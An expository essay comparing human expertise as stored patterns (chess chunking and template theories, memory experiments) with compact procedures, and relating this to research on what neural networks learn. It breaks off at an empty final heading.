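# Human expertise as a library of stored patterns, and what it suggests about neural networks

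## What is the difference between a library of patterns and a compact procedure?

Psychologists have studied experts since the 1890s, and chess players more than most, because chess has exact rules and serious players have numerical ratings. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon published the chunking theory, an influential account of what strong players have learned. According to Gobet (1998), in *Expert Memory*, the theory holds that players become experts by storing a very large number of familiar groups of pieces (a common estimate is 50,000), and that recognising one of these groups brings a suitable action to mind. Other researchers have given similar accounts of doctors and fire commanders. Skill of this kind consists mostly of remembered patterns, but one could also imagine skill that consists mostly of a few general steps applied afresh to each problem.

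The same contrast appears in research on artificial neural networks. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues ask whether networks learn algorithms such as look-ahead (working out future moves before choosing one) or rely purely on collections of simple heuristics.

A *pattern library* here means a large store of remembered configurations, each linked to a meaning, an evaluation or an action. A *compact procedure* is a short set of general steps that handles every case of a task, including new ones.

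### Multiplying by table and by columns

Suppose a pupil memorizes every product of two one-digit numbers. Counting zero, that makes 10 × 10 = 100 entries. Memorizing the products of all pairs from 0 to 99 takes 10,000 entries, and all pairs up to 999 take a million. In general, a table for numbers of up to *n* digits needs 10²ⁿ entries. Finding an answer takes one look-up in a table of any size, but the table gives no answer for pairs outside its range.

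Column multiplication, by contrast, is a compact procedure. To multiply 47 by 86, the pupil starts with 7 × 6 = 42, writes the 2 and carries the 4. Then 4 × 6 = 24, plus the carried 4, gives 28, so the first row is 282. The same steps with the 8 give 376, which moves one place to the left and becomes 3,760. The two rows add up to 4,042. Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers requires *n*² one-digit products, so longer numbers take more steps, but the pupil can multiply two-hundred-digit numbers without learning anything new.

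The procedure contains a library, since all four one-digit products in the example came from the memorised table. The table in turn relies on rules. Dotan and Zviran-Ginat (2022), in *Elementary math in elementary school*, point out that children typically memorise only the 28 products from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, because simple rules cover multiplication by 0, 1 and 2. Adults also combine memorised products with rules. In *Multiple routes to solution of single-digit multiplication problems*, LeFevre, Bisanz and colleagues (1996) found that undergraduates reported direct retrieval on about 80% of one-digit problems, and on the rest reported methods such as repeated addition or working from a neighbouring product.

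There are so many two-digit multiplication problems that each gets little practice. Ganor-Stern (2018) argues in *Do Exact Calculation and Computation Estimation Reflect the Same Skills?* that people therefore hardly ever retrieve the answers from memory and instead calculate them in steps. The 25 college students in her experiment had paper and no time limit, but got only 62% of two-digit products right. So people can make mistakes when using a procedure that is correct in every case, and mistakes alone are poor evidence that somebody lacks the procedure.

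Correct answers can also mislead us about whether someone has learned a procedure. In *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, He and Wu (2026) describe "quus", an operation invented by the philosopher Saul Kripke that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If a child has added only numbers below 57, her answers are no evidence that she is adding rather than "quadding". Telling a procedure from something that only matches it on familiar cases requires testing unfamiliar ones.

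He and Wu report that a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, reversed strings of 40 symbols without error after training but was at chance by length 50. They attribute the failure to what the learner uses to pick its next symbol. A learner that stores each symbol by its position has no training on position 41. Another learner counts up as the string comes in and down as it answers, each time retrieving the symbol that arrived when the counter last had its current value. It uses only whether two counter readings match, not the value itself. This learner faces only eight kinds of situation and has met them all by length 2, so longer strings need more memory but not a larger rule.

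This is a good account of what a compact procedure requires. It is weaker evidence about what ordinary training finds, because He and Wu built their successful system's memory by hand and trained only the controller. There are about a trillion binary strings of length 40, far too many for the Transformer to store one by one, so its failure at length 50 does not show that it had memorised its answers. A system can lack a fully general procedure without being a look-up table, and much of the research on networks concerns such systems.

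### Heuristics, and bags of them

A *heuristic* is a rule that works in a limited range of cases and is not guaranteed to be right. Programmers use heuristics where they believe no efficient general method exists. *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models* (2026) gives the example of integer programming, a family of optimisation problems.

Several weak rules together can replace a strong one. In the earlier example, 47 × 86, the first number lies between 40 and 50 and the second between 80 and 90, so the product lies between 3,200 and 4,500. The product must also end in 2, because 7 × 6 does. Each observation rules out most of the wrong answers, and a dozen more like them might leave only 4,042.

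Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, propose that language models do arithmetic in roughly this way, using a *bag of heuristics*, many narrow heuristics that together produce the output. In one model, for the prompt "226 − 68 =", they found a unit that becomes active when the result of a subtraction is between about 150 and 180, and that adds a little support to every number in that range. Other units add support on other grounds, and 158 receives the most in total. They contrast this mechanism with both a robust algorithm and memorising the training data. It also differs from a pure pattern library, where each entry supplies its own response, because a single heuristic may not be enough to determine the answer.

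### Size, specificity and control

When people argue about libraries and procedures, they often conflate three questions: how many entries a system stores, how specific each entry is, and what controls the choice. The answer to one does not necessarily determine the answers to the others.

The size of a procedure depends on how it is described. Suppose a short program that checks all 64 squares of a board in a loop is rebuilt as a circuit that makes all the checks at once. Anyone inspecting the circuit would find many local tests, though three lines could describe them all. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) gives a precise definition: a program *P* admits a succinct algorithm, relative to a chosen bound *f*, if *P* implements an algorithm *A* with size(*A*) ≤ *f*(size(*P*)). A full list of the numbers in a neural network describes the network completely, but the list is as long as the network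 and explains nothing. The relevant measure of size is therefore the length of the shortest faithful description, which is much harder to establish than the number of parts.

Specificity is about how many cases each entry covers. "7 × 6 = 42" covers one case, or two if the pupil knows that order doesn't matter. "Anything times 0 is 0" contains a variable and covers infinitely many. In *Similarity and rules*, Hahn and Chater (1998) analyse the difference by looking at how a system matches a new item against what it has stored. A rule such as "if it barks and is furry, it is a dog" ignores most details of the animal, and its condition is either met or not. Comparing the animal with remembered dogs keeps the details and allows degrees of match. Hahn and Chater call a system that uses strict matching and no abstraction a "memory bank", and the multiplication table is an example.

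Control concerns how the system chooses a response. It may recognise the case and respond at once, or it may work through intermediate results first.

In geometry, the stored patterns can be general while recognition still mostly determines what to do next. Koedinger and Anderson (1989), in *Perceptual Chunks in Geometry Problem Solving*, recorded five skilled people thinking aloud as they worked on proofs. One of them had a plan after 13 seconds and two inferences, although the written proof takes seven steps and he had not yet looked at the statement he was supposed to prove. Koedinger and Anderson explain his speed by schemas, which are clusters of facts about a typical figure. One schema covers two triangles that share a side, and says that if certain pairs of parts are equal, then all the corresponding parts are. Once he saw that figure in the diagram and knew the right pairs were equal,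 he could prove whatever the problem asked about it. The schema applies to any such triangles, whatever their size or labels, so a modest number of schemas is enough for an unlimited number of problems. Five people are a small sample, but one example is enough to show that general patterns can be combined with control mostly by recognition.

Conversely, a chess player might remember tens of thousands of configurations but use them only to pick out two or three candidate moves, then choose among these by calculation.

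| System | How many entries | How specific | What controls the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication table, 0 to 99 | 10,000 | Exact cases | Recognition |
| Column multiplication | 100 products and a few steps | Exact products, general steps | Step-by-step calculation |
| Geometry schemas | Few for the problems they cover | Patterns with variables | Mostly recognition |
| Chess player who calculates among remembered moves | Tens of thousands | Anything from exact to general | Calculation, guided by recognition |

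Some psychologists doubt that the distinction between rules and similarity is sound. Hampton (2005), in *Rules and similarity*, calls it misconceived, arguing that rules explain little unless people hold them explicitly and use them to justify what they do. Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, treats rules and similarity to stored examples as special cases of one Bayesian method of learning, though he allows that the distinction may still be useful for describing how a mind approximates that method. Hahn and Chater, who defend the distinction, show how easily rules and similarity can imitate each other. For example, any rule can be recast as a similarity judgement by calling two inputs "similar" whenever the rule gives them the same output. They reply that a rule explains behaviour only if the system contains a representation of it that affects what the system does. Newton's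 laws describe the planets' motion, but the planets contain no representation of those laws. If this reply is right, and it seems to be, then behaviour alone can't show whether a system uses rules or similarity, and researchers must also find out what is stored and how it is used.

### Human memory and the condition-action rule

Psychologists usually divide human memory into *short-term memory*, which is small and temporary, and *long-term memory*, which is large and lasting. According to Finley's *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* (2025), short-term memory lasts 15 to 20 seconds without rehearsal and holds about seven items by the classic estimate, or about four by a later one. Long-term memory has no known practical limit. The items held in short-term memory are chunks, groups of elements that a person has stored in long-term memory and recognises as one unit. For example, the letters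 F, B and I count as one item for someone who knows of the FBI, but as three for someone who doesn't.

This arrangement makes a library attractive to people. *When is working memory important for arithmetic?* compares ways of solving 5 + 7. Retrieving the answer takes one step. Splitting the sum into 5 + 5 = 10 and 10 + 2 = 12 requires holding an interim result while doing something else, which loads the small store (now called working memory).

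Retrieval can fail because similar memories interfere with each other. Dotan and Zviran-Ginat taught 16 multiplication facts to young children, four a week, and the 17 who completed the study learned better in the weeks when the four facts had few digits in common. Sapir-Yogev and Ashkenazi (2025), in *Automatic activation of the shared-digit network in the solution of complex multiplication*, cite their own earlier finding that a one-digit problem automatically activates the stored problems that share a digit with it. A library with many similar entries can therefore return the answer to a similar problem, whereas a long calculation fails when interim results get lost.

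The chunking theory links memory to action through the *condition-action rule*, which psychologists also call a production. It has the form "if this condition holds, do that". In chess, Gobet explains, the familiar chunk is the condition, and recognising it evokes the action. Both a library and a procedure can be written as rules of this kind. "If the product is 10 or more, write the units and carry the tens" is also a condition-action rule, and a handful of such rules make up column multiplication. A library and a procedure differ in how many rules they have, how general the conditions are, and whether applying one rule completes the task or begins a calculation.

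### How networks learn, and how researchers look inside

An artificial neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. A sentence or a chess position enters as lists of numbers. A *layer* multiplies these by adjustable numbers called *weights*, adds up the results, applies a simple function, such as turning negative values into zero, and passes the new numbers to the next layer. The intermediate numbers are called *activations*. The last layer produces the output, such as a probability for every possible next word.

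A network's weights start out random, and training adjusts them. A program feeds in an example, compares the network's output with the desired one, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this over a vast number of examples. In the first stage of training a language model, the desired output is the next word or word fragment of an existing text. Nobody writes a library or a procedure into the weights, and either could reduce the error.

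A typical language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out one after another in a single pass. It can carry out longer calculations by writing out interim results and reading them back in, as a pupil does with the rows of a column multiplication.

To find out what a network has learned, researchers look for *features*, which are directions or units in the activations that respond to an identifiable property of the input, like the unit for results between 150 and 180. They also train *probes*, small classifiers that read a given property from the activations. Nikankin and colleagues trained probes to read the answer to an arithmetic problem from each layer of Meta's language model Llama3-8B. At the last position of the prompt, the probes were highly accurate only from layer 16 onwards. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the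 activations, but not that the network uses it.

To test whether a model's output depends on particular activations, researchers need a *causal intervention*, which changes or removes those activations and measures the effect on the output. Nikankin and colleagues ran the model on "226 − 68 =", replaced one component's activations with the ones it had produced for "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the probability of 158 fell and the probability of 38 rose. A large shift means that the component matters for the answer. Psychologists have no comparable access to a chess master's memory and must infer its contents from recall, errors and timing.

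Language models learn largely from what people have written, and some chess networks learn from games that people have played. If the skill behind those texts and games consists mostly of stored patterns, should we expect the networks' skill to consist mostly of stored patterns too?

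## What do chess masters' memories for positions show?

The view that chess skill consists mostly of stored patterns grew out of a memory test. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed players a position from a master game they did not know, took it away after 2 to 15 seconds, and asked them to set it up from memory on another board. According to Gobet, de Groot's grandmaster (the highest title in chess) put 93% of the pieces on the right squares after viewing times of 2 to 5 seconds. The weakest player, who was about as strong as a Class A player (a good amateur two grades below master), barely managed 50%.

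The 50% is less impressive than it looks, because people can get more than 44% right by setting up an average position from master games, as de Groot pointed out (reported in Chase and Simon, 1973, *Perception in Chess*). The near-perfect score still needs explaining. One possibility is that people who become masters have unusually good memories in general. If so, they should also do well when the pieces are placed at random.

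### A master, a club player and a beginner

Chase and Simon tested this with three players: a master, a Class A player and a beginner. They took positions from published games. Half were from around the 21st move, with 24 to 26 pieces left, and half were from endgames, with 12 to 15. They made random positions by scattering the pieces from real ones over the board. Each player saw a position for five seconds before a partition hid it, then rebuilt what he could.

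On the fuller boards, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the Class A player 8 and the beginner 4. The gap was smaller in the endgames, where they placed 8, 7 and 4. On random positions, playing strength made no difference, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real games. So the master did not simply have a better memory for pieces on a board.

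Sixteen pieces is well below the 23 or 24 that de Groot's best players managed. Chase and Simon attributed this to their choice of positions, some of which came from the middle of an exchange of pieces. They tried nine calmer positions from a book of chess puzzles, and the scores rose to 81% for the master, 49% for the Class A player and 33% for the beginner. The master recognised the actual game in four of the nine, always within a second. He recalled those four boards hardly better than the other five (83% against 79%), so he was not relying mainly on a memory of whole games.

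Chase and Simon reasoned that if short-term memory has room for only about five items, a master who remembers 20 or more pieces must be grouping them into chunks of four or five. In their account, short-term memory holds only a label for each chunk, and the label leads to an arrangement that the master stored in long-term memory during years of practice. He can then recall the pieces in quick succession. On a random board he finds almost no familiar groups, so each label gives him a single piece and he does no better than a beginner.

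Chase and Simon added a copying task to find out what the chunks were. The position stayed in view on a second board to the player's left, and he could look at it as often as he liked. They assumed that he would take in one chunk per glance, and used a video recording to see which pieces he placed between glances. He rarely placed pieces from the same glance more than two seconds apart. When he looked back before placing the next piece, the gap averaged 2.8 seconds for the master and 3.5 for the beginner. The memory task has no glances to count, so they treated any pause of more than two seconds in it as the start of a new chunk.

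That rule needs independent support, because people pause for many reasons. Chase and Simon recorded five relations between each piece and the next one placed: whether one attacks the other, whether one defends the other, whether they stand on neighbouring squares, and whether they share a colour or a type. Pairs that have all of these relations except attack are nearly always neighbouring pawns, one protecting the other. Such pairs make up 1.6% of all pairs on the boards, but 23% of successive placements made within a single glance and under 1% of those separated by a new glance. In the memory task, placements after short and long pauses showed a similar contrast. Across all combinations of relations, the frequencies for short pauses correlated at 0.89 with those for single glances.

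Most of the master's chunks were ordinary. Chase and Simon identified 77 chunks in 14 positions, and 60 of them fitted at least one of three types: a chain of pawns, a castled king (one sheltering behind its pawns near a corner), or a cluster of pieces of one colour, such as two rooks guarding each other.

The relations between pieces do not alone prove that these chunks were stored patterns, because the beginner's placements showed almost the same pattern of relations as the master's (a correlation of 0.95), and a beginner can't have stored very much. Presumably anyone copying a board will pick up a row of pawns together. The master's larger chunks are better evidence, with 3.8 pieces in his first chunk against the beginner's 2.4, as is the fact that his advantage depended on the board coming from a real game.

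The master recalled more chunks than the other two players, averaging 7.7 on the fuller boards against their 5.7 and 5.3. This did not fit the idea that everybody has the same short-term memory, which predicts that a master should recall bigger chunks but not more of them. Chase and Simon suggested that he might be organising his chunks into larger groups, or working out where some of the pieces ought to have stood.

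### Chunks on a screen

Three players is a small sample, and the only master was out of practice. Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Expert Chess Memory*, repeated both tasks with 26 players, five of them masters. They replaced the board and pieces with a computer screen and a mouse, so that players had to fetch each piece separately. After subtracting the time it took to move the mouse, they found the two-second boundary again. About 80% of the gaps within a glance were shorter than two seconds, compared with only 1% of the gaps across glances.

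Players slow down as they recall more pieces, but much less within a chunk than between chunks. Gobet and Simon checked this by sorting pairs of pieces by their relations instead of by timing. Over 30 pieces, the pause between related pieces grew by about half, while the pause between unrelated pieces doubled. The long pauses therefore don't just reflect players running out of things to recall, which slows people down in most memory tests.

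The chunks were much larger than in 1973. The masters' largest chunk averaged nearly 17 pieces, whereas the 1973 master's was typically 5. Gobet and Simon attribute the difference to how many pieces a hand can hold, which is only about half a dozen. Chase and Simon's players picked up several pieces at once, so a player with a ten-piece chunk in mind had to stop and reach for more, and the pause made one chunk look like two.

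Gobet and Clarkson, in *Chunks in expert memory*, tested this explanation by having the same 12 players do the task both on a screen and with real pieces. The four masters' largest chunk averaged 14.8 pieces on the screen but 7.5 with real pieces. They recalled fewer than three chunks on the screen and 4.5 with real pieces. They got the same percentage of pieces right either way, so the equipment affected how their recall was divided into bursts, not how much they remembered. This is as expected if the hand was the problem, and it explains much of the 1973 master's surplus of chunks. The counts are slightly biased towards the theory, though, because they leave out pieces placed singly, which Gobet and Clarkson considered mostly guesses.

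They also asked the players to draw rings round the pieces that belonged together, hoping to find the same chunks. This did not work because players interpreted the instruction in very different ways. One novice ringed all the white pieces on a board and then all the black ones. The method had worked better for earlier experimenters. Gobet and Simon cite a study by Freyhoff, Gruber and Ziegler in which masters' groups averaged 3.6 pieces and weaker players' groups averaged 2.7.

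Some of the most convincing evidence for chunks comes from an experiment by Frey and Adesman, which Gobet and Simon also describe. Players watched a position build up on six slides, with about four new pieces on each, for 12 seconds in all. They recalled more of it when each slide added a chunk than when the pieces arrived column by column, and more even than when they saw the complete position for the same 12 seconds. The experimenters chose the grouping and didn't rely on pauses or rings, so the result can't be a side effect of how players handle the pieces.

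Masters who talk about a position rarely mention such groups. They name the opening or a plan instead. De Groot and Gobet have suggested that masters find the chunks too obvious to notice, or have no words for them. If either is right, a master's account of a position is a poor guide to what he has stored.

### From one second to sixty

A master's advantage could come from what he recognises at once or from what he adds as he keeps looking. A test with a single viewing time can't separate the two, so Gobet and Simon, in *Five Seconds or Sixty*, showed 20 players positions for nine different lengths of time, from 1 second to 60. The players were five masters, eight experts (the grade just below) and seven Class A players, with average Elo ratings of 2498, 2121 and 1879. Elo measures chess strength, and master level begins at about 2200. The masters saw game positions for at most 10 seconds,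 because by then they remembered nearly everything.

For each group, Gobet and Simon fitted the curve

*P* = 100 − *B* × exp(−*c*(*t* − 1))

where *P* is the percentage of pieces placed correctly and *t* is the viewing time in seconds. At *t* = 1 the exponential equals 1, so *P* = 100 − *B*. This is the share of the board that a player gets from one second's look, and *B* is the share still missing. The constant *c* describes how fast the missing part shrinks after that. Differentiating the curve gives d*P*/d*t* = *c*(100 − *P*), which means that a player gains pieces in proportion to the number he does not yet have. With *c* = 0.435, the value for masters, about 35% of the missing pieces arrive in each further second, and it takes 1.6 seconds to get half of them. With the Class A players' value of 0.033, about 3% arrive each second and it takes 21 seconds to get half.

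| Group | Game positions: recalled after 1 second (100 − *B*) | Game positions: *c* | Random positions: recalled after 1 second (100 − *B*) | Random positions: *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masters | 70.8% | 0.435 | 19.5% | 0.018 |
| Experts | 33.6% | 0.074 | 14.7% | 0.012 |
| Class A players | 24.8% | 0.033 | 9.4% | 0.006 |

On these figures, a Class A player needs about 30 seconds to remember as much of a game position as a master remembers after one second. With one second to look, masters placed about 19 of the 25 pieces and got fewer than three wrong, while Class A players placed eight or nine and got four or five wrong. The masters' advantage therefore didn't come just from being more willing to guess.

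Gobet and Simon interpret 100 − *B* as reflecting mainly the size of the chunks a player recognises first, and *c* as reflecting how quickly the player notices further chunks or adds pieces to existing ones. They estimate that forming a new chunk in long-term memory takes about 8 seconds, so very little of the steep rise in a master's recall over the first few seconds can come from forming new chunks. The master is mostly recognising chunks he already knows. The number of chunks recalled supports this reading. Masters recalled an average of 2.9 chunks after one second and never averaged more than 4.2, which is about the limit other research gives for short-term visual memory.

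The masters' *c* is the least certain estimate in the table. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.09 to 0.78, and the curve accounts for only 35% of the variance in their scores, compared with about 70% in the other two groups. One reason is that after ten seconds two of the five masters were at about 85% while the other three were above 96%. Masters almost certainly do add pieces faster, since the Class A players' interval stops at 0.042, but the ratio of 13 to 1 is too uncertain to be given much weight.

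### The advantage that does not quite vanish

Masters also recalled random positions better than Class A players did, contrary to the widely repeated claim that experts lose their whole advantage when the material is random. After five seconds, the gap was about 20 percentage points, compared with 60 for game positions. After a minute, masters recalled 72% of a random board and Class A players 36%, according to the fitted curves.

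Earlier researchers could easily have missed this because the differences are small. In *Expert Chess Memory*, Gobet and Simon found that masters, experts and Class A players recalled 19%, 14% and 12% of random boards after five seconds. Gobet and Clarkson's masters, club players and novices recalled 22%, 17% and 14%. Stronger players recalled more on average in both studies, but neither difference was statistically significant, and an experiment with three players was too small to detect such a difference. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) reviewed the experiments that had shown random boards for 3 to 10 seconds and found that strong players generally kept some of their advantage.

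The chunking theory should have predicted this small advantage, even though it explained the master's poor score on random boards by the absence of familiar chunks. Scattering 25 pieces over 64 squares will sometimes put two or three of them into a familiar arrangement by accident, and a player with a larger library will recognise more of these accidents. The advantage should also grow with time, because a master can join small chunks into larger ones while a weaker player is still collecting single pieces. A slightly better general memory among masters might explain the results on random boards equally well, but not why the gap is so much larger on game positions.

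Players remembered random boards less well and also approached them differently. In the 1998 copying task, experts and Class A players worked through 38% of the random boards strictly row by row or column by column. Only one master did this, on one board. The other masters kept trying to memorise the positions as if they came from games, and Gobet and Simon think these masters overestimated how much they could remember without familiar chunks.

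### Why the theory needed templates

Two other findings were stronger evidence against the original theory. In that theory, a player who has just seen a board holds it only as a few labels in short-term memory, so a different task between viewing and recall should push the labels out. Gobet and Clarkson report that several experimenters tried this and found only a small effect. Masters can also recall several boards shown one after another, though they have trouble with more than four or five. Short-term memory is too small to hold that much, so masters must be storing some information in long-term memory within a few seconds, even though storing each new chunk should take about 8 seconds under the theory.

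Research on trained memorisers suggested how chess masters might remember positions. With enough practice, some people can repeat up to 100 digits after hearing them at one per second. They prepare a fixed set of places in long-term memory and attach each new item to one of them, much as Roman orators memorised speeches by linking the parts to a series of locations. Psychologists call such a set of places a *retrieval structure*.

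In *Templates in Chess Memory* (1996), Gobet and Simon proposed that chess masters acquire something similar without trying to. A *template* is a large chunk with a fixed core and slots that a player can quickly fill with details of the current position. Templates develop from chunks that a player meets repeatedly with small variations. A typical template represents the position that a familiar opening produces after 10 or 15 moves.

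*Five Seconds or Sixty* gives an example of a template from CHREST, the computer program that implements the theory. In chess notation, a letter gives the column and a number gives the row. The template's core fixes 13 pieces. White has pawns on c4, e4, f3, g2 and h2, a bishop on e3 and a knight on c3, and Black has pawns on c6, d6, f7 and g6, a knight on c5 and a bishop on g7. The template also has slots for pieces that vary. Some slots belong to a square and record which piece stands there, so here the slot for g1 holds the white king. Others belong to a type of piece and record its square. In this example they place a white rook on e1, a white bishop on f1, a black knight on d7 and a black pawn on b7. Several slots stay empty. By recognizing one pattern and filling five slots, the program stores the positions of 18 pieces.

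CHREST is fast because it can fill a slot in a template in a quarter of a second, compared with 2 seconds to add information to an ordinary chunk and 8 seconds to create a new one. To find the template, it simulates a player's eye movements, taking in the squares up to two away from the point of fixation. It sorts the pieces on those squares through a *discrimination net*, a branching series of tests that ends at a stored chunk. Its short-term memory holds three chunks, and the largest stays until a larger one replaces it.

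This explains both anomalies. An interruption does little harm if the player can remember a single label, because he can recall most of the board from it. In about 8 seconds, he can also store another route to the template in long-term memory. Several boards require several labels or routes, so recall should get worse as the number of boards grows. On a random board, the pieces almost never form a pattern large enough to match a template, so the master has only his small chunks to rely on.

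In the original theory, a chunk is a particular set of pieces on particular squares, much like the entry "7 × 6 = 42" in a multiplication table. A template contains variables, so a single entry in a master's library covers many positions. It is still much less general than a compact procedure, because it doesn't help with a position that lacks its core.

The theory adds that templates carry links to plans and promising moves. A recall test can't show whether players use those links.

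For *In search of templates* (2002), Gobet and Jackson trained two people who knew virtually nothing about chess to memorise positions over 15 sessions, and compared their progress with that of the CHREST model. CHREST reproduced the general shape of their improvement, but the two people learned faster and formed larger chunks than the program did.

### Rival explanations

The template theory is only one way to repair the original account, and *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill* (2015) describes the role of chunks in recall as still under debate. Gobet, who wrote or co-wrote several of the comparisons between theories, also helped invent the template theory.

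Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch drew a different conclusion from the trained memorisers. In their 1995 theory of *long-term working memory*, experts learn to use long-term memory for temporary storage in their own field. They suggest that a chess master has a retrieval structure for the whole board, with a place for each of the 64 squares and further places for larger groupings. The master can quickly attach information to any of these places, and because the information goes into long-term memory, an interruption does little to disrupt recall.

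Gobet and Simon object that this explains too much. A master with a ready-made place for every square could attach any piece to any square, so he should remember random boards very well. In their experiment, he recalled about a fifth of a random board after one second and improved slowly with longer viewing. Ericsson and Kintsch have a possible answer. In Gobet's account of their theory, experts also store information by linking it to patterns they already know, and a random board offers few of those. But then the known patterns explain the difference between game and random boards, and the theory looks much like template theory. Gobet and Simon also complain that Ericsson and Kintsch leave the times and mechanisms too vague for definite predictions. They had some sympathy with the general idea, though, and early versions of CHREST used a similar structure for the whole board, which they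 later replaced with templates.

Vicente and Wang (1998) explain experts' recall by the constraints that real positions obey. The rules prevent pawns from standing on the first row, for example, and players' aims rule out many other arrangements that would be legal but pointless. Vicente and Wang think experts become attuned to the constraints that matter for their goals, which helps them in recall experiments. They argue that psychologists should analyse those constraints before building theories of what goes on in an expert's head.

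That may be sensible advice, but it doesn't settle why a player is attuned to the constraints of chess. He could have stored thousands of arrangements that obey them, or learned a few principles that generate such arrangements. Gobet and Clarkson make the related point that the theory includes no assumptions about internal mechanisms, and so predicts nothing about the size or number of chunks.

The two approaches can conflict on random boards, because knowing constraints should help a player little when the board violates them. An ordinary random board is an imperfect test, because it keeps some regularities of real chess, such as one king on each side. In *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory*, Gobet and Waters had 36 players of very different strengths recall positions randomised in several ways. In one condition, stronger players did significantly better, which agrees with the template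 theory and conflicts with Vicente and Wang's theory.

Other psychologists think masters remember positions partly through general concepts. The Psychonomic Society's *knowledge is still power* describes work by David Lane and Yu-Hsuan Chang, who argue that familiar patterns cannot explain all of the masters' advantage. Their example is the "bad bishop", a bishop on the same colour of square as several pawns. Two boards can both contain a bad bishop without sharing any visible arrangement of pieces, yet an expert may see at once that they are alike.

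Gobet and Simon had answered earlier proposals of this kind by saying that they specify no mechanism and do not explain masters' small advantage on random boards, where there is no opening or plan to describe. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to replace chunks with concepts, but a weaker one to Lane and Chang, who claim only that strategic knowledge explains part of the advantage. The template theory can accommodate some of this, because it links templates to strategic concepts. But "a bishop on the same colour as several pawns" is like "anything times 0 is 0" in that it has variables, where a stored configuration has particular squares, and it applies to boards the player has never seen. If such concepts help masters remember positions, then at least part of what they have stored is more general than a collection of configurations.

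## How many patterns does a master store, and how specific are they?

A master could manage with fairly few patterns if they were general concepts such as the bad bishop, but would need many more if they were particular pieces on particular squares, because each would help in so few positions. Nobody has counted the patterns, or chunks, that a master stores. The usual figure of 50,000 is an extrapolation from a computer program that Herbert Simon and Kevin Gilmartin described in *A Simulation of Memory for Chess Positions* (1973). The program itself had learned far fewer.

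### From a small program to 50,000 chunks

The program, MAPP (Memory-aided Pattern Perceiver), attempts the same recall task as the human players. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *MAPP*, it simulates eye movements, as CHREST does, and tries to recognise the cluster around each piece that stands out. Its short-term memory holds the labels of up to seven chunks. Once its memory is full or no more pieces stand out, the program looks up the chunk for each label and places those pieces on an empty board.

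MAPP also sorts clusters through a discrimination net, but each of its tests has only two outcomes, such as whether there is a white pawn on g2. Gobet (1993), in *A computer model of chess memory*, explains how nets of this family grow. If the stored chunk conflicts with the board, the program adds a test to tell them apart, which creates a new entry. If the chunk matches the board but is incomplete, the program adds the missing pieces to it. Gobet counts every node of the net as a chunk. A castled king and the same king with a knight on f3 can therefore count as two chunks, so a total of 50,000 chunks includes variants of the same pattern.

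Gobet describes MAPP as recalling positions about as well as a Class A player. The wiki gives its accuracy as 73%, which seems too high for that level, since Chase and Simon's Class A player managed 49% even on the calmer positions. *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible* (Gobet and Simon, 1998) reports that Simon and Gilmartin then estimated the net would need between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks to match a master. Authors who want a single number usually say 50,000, about the size of an educated person's vocabulary, though the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale is closer to 32,000.

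An extrapolation like this needs a curve that relates recall to the number of chunks. A later simulation by Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, suggests its shape. They tested a simplified version of CHREST at 14 stages of learning, up to 70,000 chunks, and found that this formula accounted for more than 98% of the variation in its recall:

*R* = *a* + *b* × log(*N*)

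Here *R* is the percentage of pieces recalled and *N* is the number of chunks. A logarithm makes sense because a learner tends to meet the common patterns first, so each later chunk appears on fewer boards.

The values in this example are invented. Suppose a program with 1,000 chunks recalls 45% of the pieces and gains 20 percentage points for every tenfold increase in chunks. To reach a master's 80%, it needs another 35 points, or 35 / 20 = 1.75 tenfold increases, which is 1,000 × 10^1.75, or about 56,000 chunks. The estimate rises to about 88,000 if the program gains 18 points per tenfold increase, and falls to about 39,000 if it gains 22.

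In general, with *N*₀ chunks and a recall of *R*₀ at the start,

*N* = *N*₀ × 10^((*R* − *R*₀) / *b*)

Because the slope is in the exponent, a 1% error in it changes the estimate by about 4% near 56,000 chunks. In this example, halving the slope from 35 to 17.5 would raise the estimate from 10,000 chunks to 100,000, which spans the whole published range. The estimate also depends on the recall target. With a slope of 20, a master who recalls 75% needs 32,000 chunks, and one who recalls 85% needs 100,000.

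The slope also depends on how the program works. Gobet's 1993 version of CHREST had learned 630, 2,175 and 3,646 chunks when he tested it at three stages, and its recall hardly improved from one to the next. Extending that line to a master's score would give an absurdly large number of chunks. The simplified 1996 version's recall improved steadily, but Gobet and Simon scored it generously. They counted a piece as recalled if it belonged to any chunk the program had recognised in 20 fixations, and did not penalise wrong pieces.

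Later experiments also contradict MAPP's assumptions. It was built to recall up to seven small chunks, but masters were found to recall three or four, some with more than ten pieces. Large patterns recur less often than small ones, which raises the number a master needs, while slots in templates lower it by letting one entry cover many positions. There is no reason to expect these two corrections to cancel out, so although 50,000 may still be about right, the original calculation is no longer a good reason to believe it.

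### Is there enough time to learn them?

One way to check the estimate is to calculate how long the learning would take. The usual assumption, which Gobet and Simon take from experiments on verbal learning, is 8 seconds per new chunk. At that rate, 50,000 chunks would take about 111 hours, and the range of 10,000 to 100,000 chunks would take about 22 to 222 hours.

This shows that the estimate is possible, but not much more. Serious players spend thousands of hours on chess, which is enough time to learn far more than 100,000 chunks. The calculation also assumes that a player learns each chunk in one go and never forgets it, as CHREST does, whereas people need repetition and do forget.

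Templates take much longer to learn than chunks. Gobet and Simon suggested in 1996 that learning one template might take hours, and that masters have several thousand. At two hours each, 3,000 templates would take 6,000 hours of study. On these rough figures, most of the time it takes to become a master would go into learning templates, and the number of chunks would be a poor guide to that time.

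### Would fewer, more general patterns do?

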